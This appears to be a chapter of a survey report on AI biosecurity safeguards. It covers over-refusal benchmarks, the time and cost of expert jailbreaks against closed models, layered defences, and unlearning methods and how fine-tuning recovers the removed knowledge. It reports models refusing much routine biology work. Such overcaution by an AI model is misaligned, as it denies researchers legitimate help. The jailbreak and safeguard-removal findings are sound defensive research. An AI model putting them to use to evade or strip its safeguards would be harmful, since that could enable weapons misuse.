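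The design of the benchmark explains part of the gap between the two groups. The routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", and the writers kept obvious warning terms out of the concealed hazards, so a filter that reacts to words was bound to do badly. A harmful user who doesn't hide the purpose of a request would be easier to catch, so the low refusal rates on concealed hazards don't describe misuse in general. Wintermute and colleagues also stress that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, and that a cautious provider might reasonably refuse some of them. Even so, a system that refuses three quarters of work adapted from published papers seriously hinders biologists.

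Providers disagree widely about how much to refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 models the same biology prompts. The prompts came in groups of three that set the same task and differed only in the biological target and its official risk class. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models. Differences in ability can't plausibly explain this range, and the company that made a model was a good predictor of its refusal rate. These rates can also change quickly. LatchBio, whose researchers helped build BioSecBench-Refusal, later found that Grok 4.6 had the best combined result of any model it had tested, a large improvement on earlier versions.

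A filter doesn't have to cause over-refusal. BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has one set of requests that a model should refuse and another that it should answer. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, when Google added a filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro, refusals rose by almost 30% on the first set and didn't change on the second. BioTIER tests whether a filter can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones when the difference is in the request. In BioSecBench-Refusal, that difference is hidden in data, which could explain why the two tests' results seem to conflict.

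Even stronger systems still have some trade-off between refusing harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. In SecureBio's tests for OpenAI, the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests they should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also blocked 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%.

### How long experts need with closed models

The usual measure for closed models is how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable way past the safeguards that works on many harmful requests. For procedures, a universal jailbreak matters more than an isolated lapse because someone carrying out a long task needs accurate help repeatedly.

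The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the best-known figures on how long it takes to bypass a model's safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. His team took about 10 minutes to bypass the safeguards on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort. The team had nevertheless found a bypass for every system it had tested.

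The team needed only 10 minutes partly because it used an already public method, whereas the seven hours included a search for a new one. As with fine-tuning, copying the result takes much less time.

The time needed to bypass a model's refusals also depends on the subject. On one model, Davies reports about five hours for requests related to biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. He attributes these differences to deliberate investment. In a public competition, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted bypasses, so greater capability alone doesn't make a model hard to bypass.

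The most recent bypass time comes from an April 2026 evaluation of safeguards against cyber misuse. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's experts spent six hours developing a bypass for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Some of these requests involved multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Six hours is close to the earlier seven, but the subjects and the experts' methods had changed, so the two figures don't show that safeguards had stopped improving.

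In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI compared models by estimating how much an adversary would have to spend to find a general bypass using FAR.AI's automated tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a general bypass as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no general bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

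These amounts assume a low-effort adversary, and FAR.AI found that expert skill increased the number of successful bypasses about tenfold for some models. The $14,000 figure is also a projection from failed searches. The differences between companies are more reliable than the exact amounts because all four models were given the same tests. These differences also limit what any one company can achieve, since a user refused by one model can try another.

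OpenAI reports that four private companies searched Astra for bypasses that met OpenAI's criteria for cyber misuse and found none. OpenAI's own searches did find new ways to get help with exploits, which the company says it has since addressed. Its testers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which an ordinary adversary can't do.

### Refusal as one layer among several

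Developers reply that refusals don't have to stop everything, because they are only one layer of protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three layers against cyber misuse: the model's own refusals, automatic classifiers that monitor its inputs and outputs, and later investigation of suspicious accounts. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic made the same argument after a researcher claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said that its most important safeguards are separate from the model, so overcoming the refusals does not disable them. For cyber requests, Anthropic uses classifiers that pass the conversation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which limits what a user gains even if that model then helps.

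How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusals miss 10% of harmful requests and a filter also misses 10%. If the failures are independent, both miss only

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

If the same disguise fools both the model's refusals and the classifiers, they may still miss 10% together. OpenAI says it trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Separate training should help, but two systems that both respond to alarming words could still share a weakness.

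The layered defence is strongest against long procedures. OpenAI says it worries less about a single answer getting past one layer, because it expects someone attempting a biological attack to need repeated, tailored help at many stages. Each request gives the filters another chance to detect misuse and gives the company more evidence for banning the account. Monitoring an account over weeks also partly addresses the problem of requests that look harmless one at a time, because it can reveal patterns that aren't visible in a single message.

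But the expert-time figures already include some of these layers. Davies's team attacked complete systems, including any filters the company had, and bypassed every system. On the best-protected subjects, the layers have increased the time needed for a bypass from minutes to hours. Bans may add more protection than these tests suggest, because testers can usually keep working after behaviour that would get an ordinary user banned.

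For an open-weight model, the safeguards that still work are outside the model. Wintermute and colleagues list screening by DNA synthesis companies, institutional oversight of laboratories and the practical difficulty of making a weapon. These apply whatever model someone uses, but most of them concern biology, and someone attacking a computer network faces no equivalent of a DNA supplier that can refuse an order.

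## Unlearning by further training

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. Most unlearning methods also use fine-tuning, but they try to remove the knowledge by training the model to perform badly on forget-set texts. Test scores usually fall, but they tend to rise again after further fine-tuning, largely because of how these methods train the model.

### Two goals in one loss

Nearly all of these methods minimise a sum of two terms:

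total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and the retain loss is low when the model handles the retain set as it did before. Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. Suppose a small change to the weights would lower the forget loss by 2 and raise the retain loss by 0.5. With α = 1 the total falls by 1.5, so training pushes the weights towards the change, but with α = 5 the total rises by 0.5, so training pushes them away from it.

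There is no standard value for α. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* reports that the best value differed so much between models and datasets that its method adjusts α during training. The final values for four models of similar size ranged from 0.41 to 78.

The choice of retain set also affects how well unlearning works. Li and colleagues collected harmless texts on biology and computing to use as retain sets, but the first version of their method used general encyclopaedia articles instead. Unlearning worked better when the retain and forget sets were clearly different, because training on texts closely related to the forget set taught the model some of the unwanted knowledge again. However, nothing in the training then protects harmless knowledge of related subjects, which helps explain why RMU halved a model's score on ordinary virology questions.

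The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, sort forget losses by whether they act on the probability of particular texts, the model's whole distribution over possible next words, or its internal activations.

### Making the forget set improbable

Gradient ascent is the simplest method, and it runs ordinary training backwards. A model normally learns by making its training texts more probable. Gradient ascent makes the forget set less probable by minimising

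forget loss = average of log p(y | x)

where x is a prompt from the forget set, y is its continuation and p is the probability that the model gives to y.

This loss has no lower limit. The logarithm falls by about 2.3 whenever the probability falls tenfold, so going from one in a million to one in ten million lowers the loss as much as going from 10% to 1%. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the training updates therefore stay about the same size even after the model has forgotten a text, and the weights keep moving away from their starting values. In their tests, forgetting improved briefly and then worsened, while the model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and it began to write gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

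The forget set adds to the damage. Qiu and colleagues note that much of its text usually has nothing to do with the target knowledge. For example, gradient ascent on a sentence about letting down a mainspring also makes words such as "the" and "before" less probable.

Negative preference optimisation slows the process down. It adapts direct preference optimisation by keeping only the rejected answer from each pair. Let r be the probability of a forget-set answer under the new model divided by its probability under the original. The loss is

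forget loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Differentiating this loss gives the same push as gradient ascent, multiplied by

weight = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start of training, r is 1, so the weight is 1. With β = 1, the weight drops to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as probable as it was, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as probable. Training then has little further effect on that answer and acts mainly on those the model still gives. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1, and the method becomes gradient ascent in the limit.

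Zhang and colleagues tested their unlearning method on a model that had learned invented biographies of 200 fictional authors. Earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth of the biographies without ruining the model, while theirs gave reasonable results for half of them. Their method is much more stable, but the result isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed, because the training stops lowering an answer's probability once the answer is improbable, whether or not the underlying knowledge is gone. The model had also learned the biographies through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that such knowledge is easier to unlearn than knowledge from pretraining.

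### Scrambling the representations

RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, works on the model's internal representations and not on its output. Let h(t) be the representation of a piece of text t at one chosen layer. The two terms are

forget loss = average over forget texts of the sum of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain texts of the sum of ‖h_new(t) − h_original(t)‖²

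where ‖ ‖² means squared distance. The developer picks the direction u at random before training and keeps it fixed, and the number c sets how far along that direction the target lies. Training moves the representations of all forget texts towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive little that they can use. Unlike gradient ascent, this loss has a minimum, which is zero when every representation has reached the target.

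Li and colleagues at first had some evidence that the knowledge was really gone. They tested an early version of the method, which used directions from "expert" to "novice" instead of a random direction. They trained a simple classifier to pick out the right answers to WMDP questions from the unlearned model's activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for adversarial prompts. The search got the answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

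The prompt search covered only one question in each of two subjects, and both tests looked at activations or outputs, which the method scrambles. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which the method had altered much less. The early version changed only three neighbouring layers, while Zephyr-7B, the smaller of the two models used, has 32.

*Model Unlearning Objectives*, published in May 2026, replaces the squared distance with a measure of direction. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so the new forget loss for each piece of text is

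1 − cos(h_new(t), u)

and the retain loss changes in the same way. The reasoning is that direction carries the meaning, so training shouldn't waste effort on matching length as well. The study combines forgetting and general ability into one score:

score = (1 − W) × M

Here W is accuracy on WMDP and M is accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU, both rescaled so that guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. A model that fell to chance on WMDP and got 60% on MMLU would score 0.47. The table also includes "adaptive RMU", a variant that adjusts c to the size of the representations.

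| Model | Untouched | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The cosine variant did best on three models and failed completely on Llama. A score of zero almost certainly means that the model's general knowledge fell to the level of guessing, since the only other possible cause is a perfect score on WMDP. Adaptive RMU failed in the same way on Mistral. On Qwen, no method improved the score by more than 0.03. Developers therefore can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another of the same size. The study didn't fine-tune the models afterwards, so its results don't show how durable the unlearning is.

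Circuit breaking has no fixed target. It turns the representation of a harmful text away from the direction it originally had, until the two are at right angles. The forget loss can be written as

max(0, cos(h_new(t), h_original(t)))

which reaches zero at a right angle and gives no reward for turning further. Each text can end up somewhere different, as long as the original pattern is gone.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) compared circuit breaking with ordinary refusal training on the same Llama model in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The circuit-broken model resisted adversarial prompts and was almost as good in conversation as the original. After fine-tuning attacks, however, it complied with 84.8% of harmful test requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the model with only refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues were promoting a rival method and averaged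 over only five attacks, so it is uncertain which of the two models is more resistant to fine-tuning. But circuit breaking clearly gave no lasting protection against attackers who could change the weights.

### Imitating a novice

Random targets make a model write strangely about forbidden subjects. Erasure of Language Memory, or ELM, gives the model something sensible to say instead. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, start from the fact that a language model can already imitate people with different levels of knowledge. If a text begins by saying that its writer is an expert, the model predicts different words from those it predicts for a novice. The method uses this difference to define a target distribution:

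P_target(X) ∝ P(X) × [P(X | novice) / P(X | expert)]^η

where X is the text to be predicted, P is the original model's probability and η sets the strength of the change. Training then makes the new model's predictions match the target on the forget set, and match the original model's predictions on the retain set.

Suppose a sentence about clock repair begins "First release the" and only two words can follow. The original model gives "mainspring" 60% and "screws" 40%. After an introduction by an expert, these become 80% and 20%, and after one by a novice, 20% and 80%. With η = 1, the target multiplies the original probabilities by 0.25 and 4, which gives 0.15 and 1.6. Rescaled to add up to 1, "mainspring" falls to about 9% and "screws" rises to about 91%. A model trained to match this target would usually say to start with the screws, as a beginner might.

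ELM lowered scores more consistently than RMU. On the chat version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, ELM cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 71.3% to 32.2%, while RMU cut it to 46.2%. ELM also did less harm to the model's general knowledge. It lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.4% to about 32%. Models also wrote better after ELM than after RMU. Gandikota and colleagues used a different language model to measure the perplexity of Zephyr-7B's text on the erased subjects, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. It was 6.0 for the original model, 10.9 after ELM and 24.8 after RMU. Smaller models needed an extra loss term to keep their writing fluent, but larger ones didn't.

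For a dangerous procedure, believable novice answers might be better than gibberish because bad advice wastes an attacker's time, but they could also mislead a student who asks an innocent question. As a way to remove knowledge, ELM has the same weakness as the other methods. Its training target specifies only what the model should write, so the model can learn to write like a novice while keeping the knowledge, as the original model did whenever it was instructed to.

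### Rehearsing the attack

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, makes later fine-tuning part of the training. Tamirisa and colleagues begin with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then repeat a cycle:

1. They copy the model and fine-tune the copy for a short while, as an adversary would.
2. They measure how much hazardous knowledge the copy has recovered.
3. They adjust the original model so that the same attack would recover less next time.
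4. They also correct the original model for any loss of ability on harmless text.

In the notation of the two-term loss, the forget loss now applies to the model after an attack:

total loss = λ₁ × average over attacks of L_forget(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, attack(θ) for the weights after simulated fine-tuning, and λ₁ and λ₂ for the importance of each term. Working out exactly how a change to θ would affect the result of a whole fine-tuning run is too expensive, so the method treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

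The form of the forget loss strongly affected how long the model resisted attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the correct text improbable after an attack, it learned to resist only the first few steps and then quickly recovered the knowledge. Rewarding it instead for being as uncertain as possible about the next word eventually produced resistance that lasted through the whole simulated attack.

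In 2024 they reported that, averaged over many kinds of fine-tuning attack, the protected model scored 35.2% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for a model with no defence. In chemistry and cybersecurity it stayed below 29%. They concluded that substantial resistance to tampering was achievable, which many researchers had doubted. They also reported that accuracy on other subjects fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and that the defence was weaker against some attacks unlike those in its training.

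Those two admissions point to the method's later difficulties. A model trained against a sample of attacks can learn to resist those attacks, but a real adversary can try others. Qi and colleagues later restored most of the lost score in outside tests. The gain was also much smaller when Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to protect refusals. After tampering, the model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests instead of 72.5%. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

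### Forgetting everything except one subject

A forget set can't list everything dangerous. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, published in April, therefore specify only what the model should keep. The model writes varied text of its own, and training makes it as uncertain as possible about that text while also training it on the subject to be kept:

total loss = λ × average of log p(x) + (1 − λ) × retain loss

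This looks like gradient ascent, but x is text that the model generates, so the text changes as the model changes. The loss also has a minimum, which the model reaches when it gives every possible next word the same probability.

Sasaki and colleagues applied Exclusive Unlearning to four small models, retaining either medicine or mathematics. In the medicine experiments, the original models gave harmful answers to between 10% and 53% of adversarial prompts. Exclusive Unlearning reduced this to at most 0.3%, while ordinary unlearning from a list of harmful examples left it between 21% and 42%. The comparison suggests that adversarial prompts get past ordinary unlearning by making a harmful request look like a general one, and that a model that has lost its general abilities can't answer the disguised request. The system replaced near-random output with a fixed refusal.

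The models lost much of their ability. One with 7 billion parameters went from solving 71% of a set of school mathematics problems to 0.4%. A hospital could still use such a model, but it would not work as a general assistant for the public.

Such a broad loss of capability is attractive in principle when the hazard is a procedure, because it also removes the general reasoning that a model could use to work out a missing step. But the medical version is poorly suited to biological hazards. The model forgot the harmful test requests so thoroughly because they were far from medicine in its representations. It could still answer many general questions about health and biology, which were close to medicine, and it might well retain hazardous biology for the same reason.

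Sasaki and colleagues then briefly fine-tuned one of their models on a small set of harmless instructions, and the rate of harmful answers rose to about 40%. They conclude that the method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and they recommend it only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards, which rules out open release. The result is especially informative because the training had tried to remove almost everything, yet a little fine-tuning on harmless topics restored abilities that the new data did not cover.

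### A thin change over intact knowledge

The leading explanation for these failures is that further training leaves the knowledge in the weights and adds a small change that blocks or redirects it. Every forget loss described so far measures outputs or activations, so a model can satisfy it without losing the knowledge. Fine-tuning usually finds a solution near the starting weights, and removing the knowledge would take a much larger change that the loss doesn't reward. Later fine-tuning then only has to undo the block. Consistent with this explanation, Deeb and Roger found that unlearned models regained at least 88% of their original accuracy on facts absent from the fine-tuning data.

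Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this most directly by asking whether unlearning would last if it were perfect as judged by the model's behaviour. They used small models, with 100 million parameters in the language experiment, so that they could also train the ideal comparison, a model built from scratch without the unwanted material. One experiment aimed to remove Korean text and keep English, and the other aimed to remove multiplication and division and keep addition and subtraction.

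In one experiment, researchers took a model that had learned everything and trained it to copy the output probabilities of an ideal model, one that had never learned the unwanted material, until the two were almost indistinguishable. No practical unlearning method can do this, because the ideal model doesn't normally exist. When the researchers then fine-tuned both models on the unwanted material, the copy relearned it much faster than the ideal model learned it.

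A third model served as a control. It was trained to copy the same outputs but started from random weights, and it relearned about as slowly as the ideal model. Both copies had the same teacher and nearly the same behaviour, so the difference in their relearning speed must have come from what was already in their starting weights. Models' general ability to learn quickly can't explain the fast recovery, since the ideal model would then have learned just as fast.

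The experiment is limited because Korean made up half of that model's training data, whereas hazardous biology is a tiny part of an ordinary model's. Knowledge that appears less often in training may leave a weaker trace. Still, the experiment shows that a better forget loss on the model's outputs would not be enough on its own.

### Copying the model without its memory

The control experiment also suggests distillation as a remedy. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher has unlearned a subject and the student starts from random weights, the student can learn only what the teacher's outputs still contain, not the knowledge that remains suppressed in the teacher's weights.

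Lee and colleagues tried this with three ordinary unlearning methods, including RMU. In both experiments, the students relearned the unwanted material more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen it. The result depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, the best teacher still solved 80% of the addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. The RMU teacher solved 62% and 6.8%, and its student's unlearning was noticeably less durable.

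Training a student from scratch costs about as much as training a new model. To save some of that cost, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model partially and then repair it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

start = (1 − m) × unlearned weights + m × b × random noise

where m is the share of the old weights that the noise replaces and b sets the size of the noise. With m = 0 the student is simply the unlearned model, and with m = 1 and b = 1 it starts from scratch. More damage costs more to repair and makes relearning slower. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires somebody to classify all of it. Lee and colleagues report that the method made unlearning more durable on WMDP as well.

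For a leading model, 60% of the training cost is a lot to spend on one safeguard. But many companies already distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and unlearning the large model first would add little to the cost of distillation. The safeguard would protect only the small model, which is often the one a company is willing to release.

### Whether slower relearning is worth having

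Defenders of the other methods can accept that the knowledge stays in the weights and still argue that it helps to make recovery harder. That argument depends on how much extra effort recovery takes and who has to make it.

Tian and Zhou's *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* presents one of the newer, longer-lasting methods. It first finds the attention heads (the components that pass information between parts of a text) that matter most for the forget set. It then alternates between ordinary RMU and training small disturbances in those heads to bring the original answers back, so that the model has to keep forgetting in spite of them. Like TAR, the method trains the model against a simulated attack, but the attack is on the activations instead of the weights.

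They tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions, then fine-tuned it on up to 50 texts from the forget set. Their figures can be converted into the share of lost accuracy that came back:

| Fine-tuning texts | RMU | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 10% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |

The method clearly delays recovery. The difference is large after ten texts, but most of the accuracy returns after 50. Fifty texts is very little training, and Tian and Zhou didn't test more.

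In their other test, which is harder to interpret, Tian and Zhou fine-tuned the models on general encyclopaedia text. Both RMU and the new method held up almost perfectly, while negative preference optimisation lost most of its effect. Tian and Zhou attribute the disagreement with Łucki and colleagues' earlier result to the format of the fine-tuning data, because the earlier team used multiple-choice questions instead of ordinary documents. If they are right, the same safeguard can look durable or fragile depending on the format, and an adversary will use whichever format removes the safeguard.

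Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested many of these methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and varied the fine-tuning settings. They counted the steps until the model scored above 60% on WMDP's biology questions. These are the fastest averages for each:

| Safeguard | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| ELM | 20 |
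| RMU | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 23 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 40 |
| TAR | 66 |

The model with no safeguard also needed some fine-tuning steps, because it started at only 48% in this test. TAR lasted 66 steps, more than six times as long, but that much fine-tuning still takes very little compute.

Rosati and colleagues also ask how far this kind of resistance could go. Fine-tuning works by taking repeated steps downhill on a loss. In a simple case, the theory gives the number of steps as roughly

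steps ≈ (L × distance)² / ε²

where "distance" is how far the weights have to move, ε is how close to finished the training has to get, and L measures how sharply the loss curves. Sharper curves force smaller steps, so doubling L means four times as many. A developer can do little about the distance, because a pretrained model is already close to being good at most tasks. Trapping the training in a dead end is also impractical, since large networks have few dead ends and finding them is very hard. That leaves the curvature.

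One defence greatly increases the curvature without changing the model's answers. It changed scores on general tests by at most about one percentage point. When the defence was strong enough, ordinary fine-tuning ruined the model before it could relearn anything. The same happened with a model of 20 billion parameters.

Rosati and colleagues then proved that their own defence can't stop a determined expert. An adversary who understands it can restore fast training, and the work required grows only in proportion to the size of the model. Making the defence ten times stronger adds only a fixed amount of work. Under fairly mild assumptions, the proof covers a broad class of methods that slow relearning. They conclude that resisting skilled attackers will require a different kind of method.

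They still see a use for slowing relearning when there is no deliberate attack, for example to stop a customer's harmless fine-tuning from accidentally weakening a safeguard. The case for slowing it is strong there but weak for open weights, where one skilled person can restore the knowledge and share the resulting model with everyone else. The evidence so far suggests that distillation, unlike the other methods, can make relearning take nearly as much effort as teaching the subject to a model that never knew it, which is the most that any change to the weights could be expected to achieve.

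### What these methods were asked to forget

Almost none of this research deals with whole procedures. The table shows what each method was meant to remove in the main tests and how the researchers checked.

| Method | Forget set | Test of forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation | Biographies of fictional authors | Questions about the authors |
| RMU and its cosine variant | Biology papers and passages from GitHub | WMDP |
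| Circuit breaking | Harmful inputs | Harmful requests; WMDP |
| ELM | Short extracts from the WMDP texts and the Harry Potter novels | Multiple-choice questions |
| TAR | Texts on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | WMDP; harmful requests |
| Exclusive Unlearning | Text written by the model itself | Harmful requests |
| Tian and Zhou's method | Biology papers | WMDP |
| Distillation after unlearning | Korean text; multiplication and division | Predicting Korean; solving new problems |

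Some of these forget sets must contain procedures, since biology papers usually describe their methods. But the training doesn't treat a procedure as a unit. ELM's extracts were at most 700 characters (roughly 110 words), too short for most long procedures. A model trained on such fragments could learn to do badly on each step without losing the order of the steps or the ability to tell when one has gone wrong. Neither WMDP nor the tests with harmful requests would reveal this, because neither checks whether a full set of instructions would work.

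The arithmetic experiment comes closest to testing procedural knowledge. Multiplication requires carrying out steps in order, and Lee and colleagues used new problems, some in words, so the model couldn't just recall the answers. Distillation made this skill harder to relearn, as it did for Korean. This is encouraging, but each problem has a single short answer and gives the model no feedback along the way. No one appears to have tested whether distillation, or any other method in the table, removes the ability to notice and correct mistakes.

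## Subtracting representations from a model

A developer can try to find the part of a model that represents a hazardous subject and subtract it, instead of training the model to do badly on that subject. Subtraction often takes less compute than training, and the developer can see exactly what changes. But it assumes that the knowledge is in a part of the model that can be isolated. The evidence for this is much better for simple concepts, such as the sentiment of a sentence, than for procedures.

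### Knowledge as a direction

A model's representation of a text at one layer is a list of several thousand numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and a representation that points further in that direction expresses the concept more strongly. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found such directions for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal. A whole subject may need several directions, which together span a subspace.

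Researchers usually find a direction by comparing two sets of texts, such as one on clock repair and one on general history. They might subtract the average activation on the history texts from the average activation on the clock repair texts, or they might train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the direction, as Dang and colleagues did. Both methods find a direction that separates the texts, but the model doesn't necessarily use that direction when it answers questions about clock repair.

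A developer can then subtract in three ways. Subtraction in the weights moves the whole model away from a copy that has learned the unwanted material. Subtraction at run time changes the activations each time the model processes a text, without changing the weights. A permanent edit builds a similar subtraction into a weight matrix, the table of numbers that turns one set of activations into the next. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets any changes made to its weights, but can leave out a run-time step.

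### Subtracting weights

*Task vectors* are the simplest form of subtraction in the weights. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted behaviour and records how far each weight moved:

τ = θ_finetuned − θ_old

The developer then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ_old − λτ

where λ sets the size of the move. If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.53 (invented figures), then with λ = 1 the new weight is 0.47. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes τ as a displacement in a space of capabilities, so that reversing it should move the model away from the capability. It lists restricted knowledge among the things developers might remove this way.

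*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) reports that this subtraction reduced the share of toxic text generated by GPT-2 Large, a small model, from 4.8% to 0.8%, and barely changed how well the model predicted encyclopaedia articles. Gradient ascent also reduced toxicity, but damaged the model's general ability too much.

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, applied the idea to harmful requests. They found that a copy trained only to answer such requests gave a poor task vector, so they also trained it to give harmful answers that didn't match the request, which exposed it to a wider range of harmful text. In addition, they trained the copy to answer ordinary prompts differently from the original model. Because the subtraction reverses whatever the copy has learned, this should bring the answers to ordinary prompts back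 towards the original.

On Llama-2-7B, the full method cut harmful answers from 57% to 3%, while the plain task vector cut them only to 35%. Perplexity on ordinary prompts rose from 19.8 to 24.9 with the full method and to 72.2 with the plain task vector. The answers to ordinary prompts were still fluent but had changed a good deal. On a measure of similarity to the original model's answers, the original model scored 0.85 and the new model scored −1.21. Fine-tuning on harmless data alone also lowered the score, to −0.85, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean worse answers.

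Liu and colleagues tested direct requests and say that resistance to adversarial prompting is unknown. They also measured how often the model gave harmful answers, not what it knew, so the fall to 3% could mean that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

A task vector also contains more than the unwanted behaviour. A model trained on toxic text also learns about grammar, conversation and anything else in the text. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting plain task vectors couldn't make Llama-2-7B less toxic without harming its reasoning and general knowledge, because toxicity shared components with harmless skills. The paper's method compares the toxic vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models, trained on material that included physics books and novels, and subtracts only what is unique to toxicity.

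The same difficulty appears in theory. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that subtraction can remove one task and keep another if the two are unrelated or contradictory. The proof assumes a simplified setting in which each task is to sort inputs into two groups. Hazardous and ordinary biology are related and don't contradict each other, so the proof doesn't cover removing the first while keeping the second, which is the case that matters most here.

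### A toy example of collateral damage

Subtraction from activations uses a similar idea on a smaller scale. Let h be an activation and v a direction of length 1 that represents the knowledge to be removed. The dot product h·v measures how far h points along v, and the edit removes exactly that much:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Suppose activations have only two numbers and v = (0.6, 0.8). A text on a hazardous subject produces the activation (2, 1), and a harmless text produces (1, 0). The hazardous activation has a dot product with v of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so it becomes

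(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The harmless one has a dot product of 0.6, so it becomes

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

Neither activation now has any component along v. But the harmless activation has lost 36% of its squared length, and its second number has gone from zero to −0.48. Later layers will therefore receive a signal that the harmless text did not produce, and may process the text badly.

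The damage depends on how much a harmless activation overlaps with v. The subtraction would not change a harmless activation at right angles to v, such as (0.8, −0.6). The share of squared length that an activation loses is the square of the cosine of its angle with v. Here the cosine is 0.6, so the share is 0.6² = 0.36. Overlaps will probably be large in a subject whose harmless and hazardous parts share vocabulary and concepts.

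A two-dimensional example exaggerates how much the edit destroys. Removing v leaves only one direction, so both results lie on the same line and differ only in length. In a real model, thousands of other directions remain, so the edit preserves more harmless knowledge, but it can also leave hazardous knowledge that doesn't lie along v.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Some methods come with a proof. A linear reader is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear reader can detect a concept better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same with and without the concept:

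average of h with the concept = average of h without it

This is because a linear reader's average score for a group of texts equals its score for the group's average activation. Two groups with the same average activation therefore get the same average score from every linear reader.

The toy subtraction doesn't meet this condition. If the hazardous and harmless texts have averages of (2, 1) and (1, 0), the edited averages are (0.8, −0.6) and (0.64, −0.48). A linear reader could still use the difference between them, even though nothing remains along v. The original averages differ by (1, 1), and removing that direction takes both to (0.5, −0.5). LEACE calculates the edit that equalises the averages while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the data to vary equally in every direction, removes the part that correlates with the concept, then restores the original scale.

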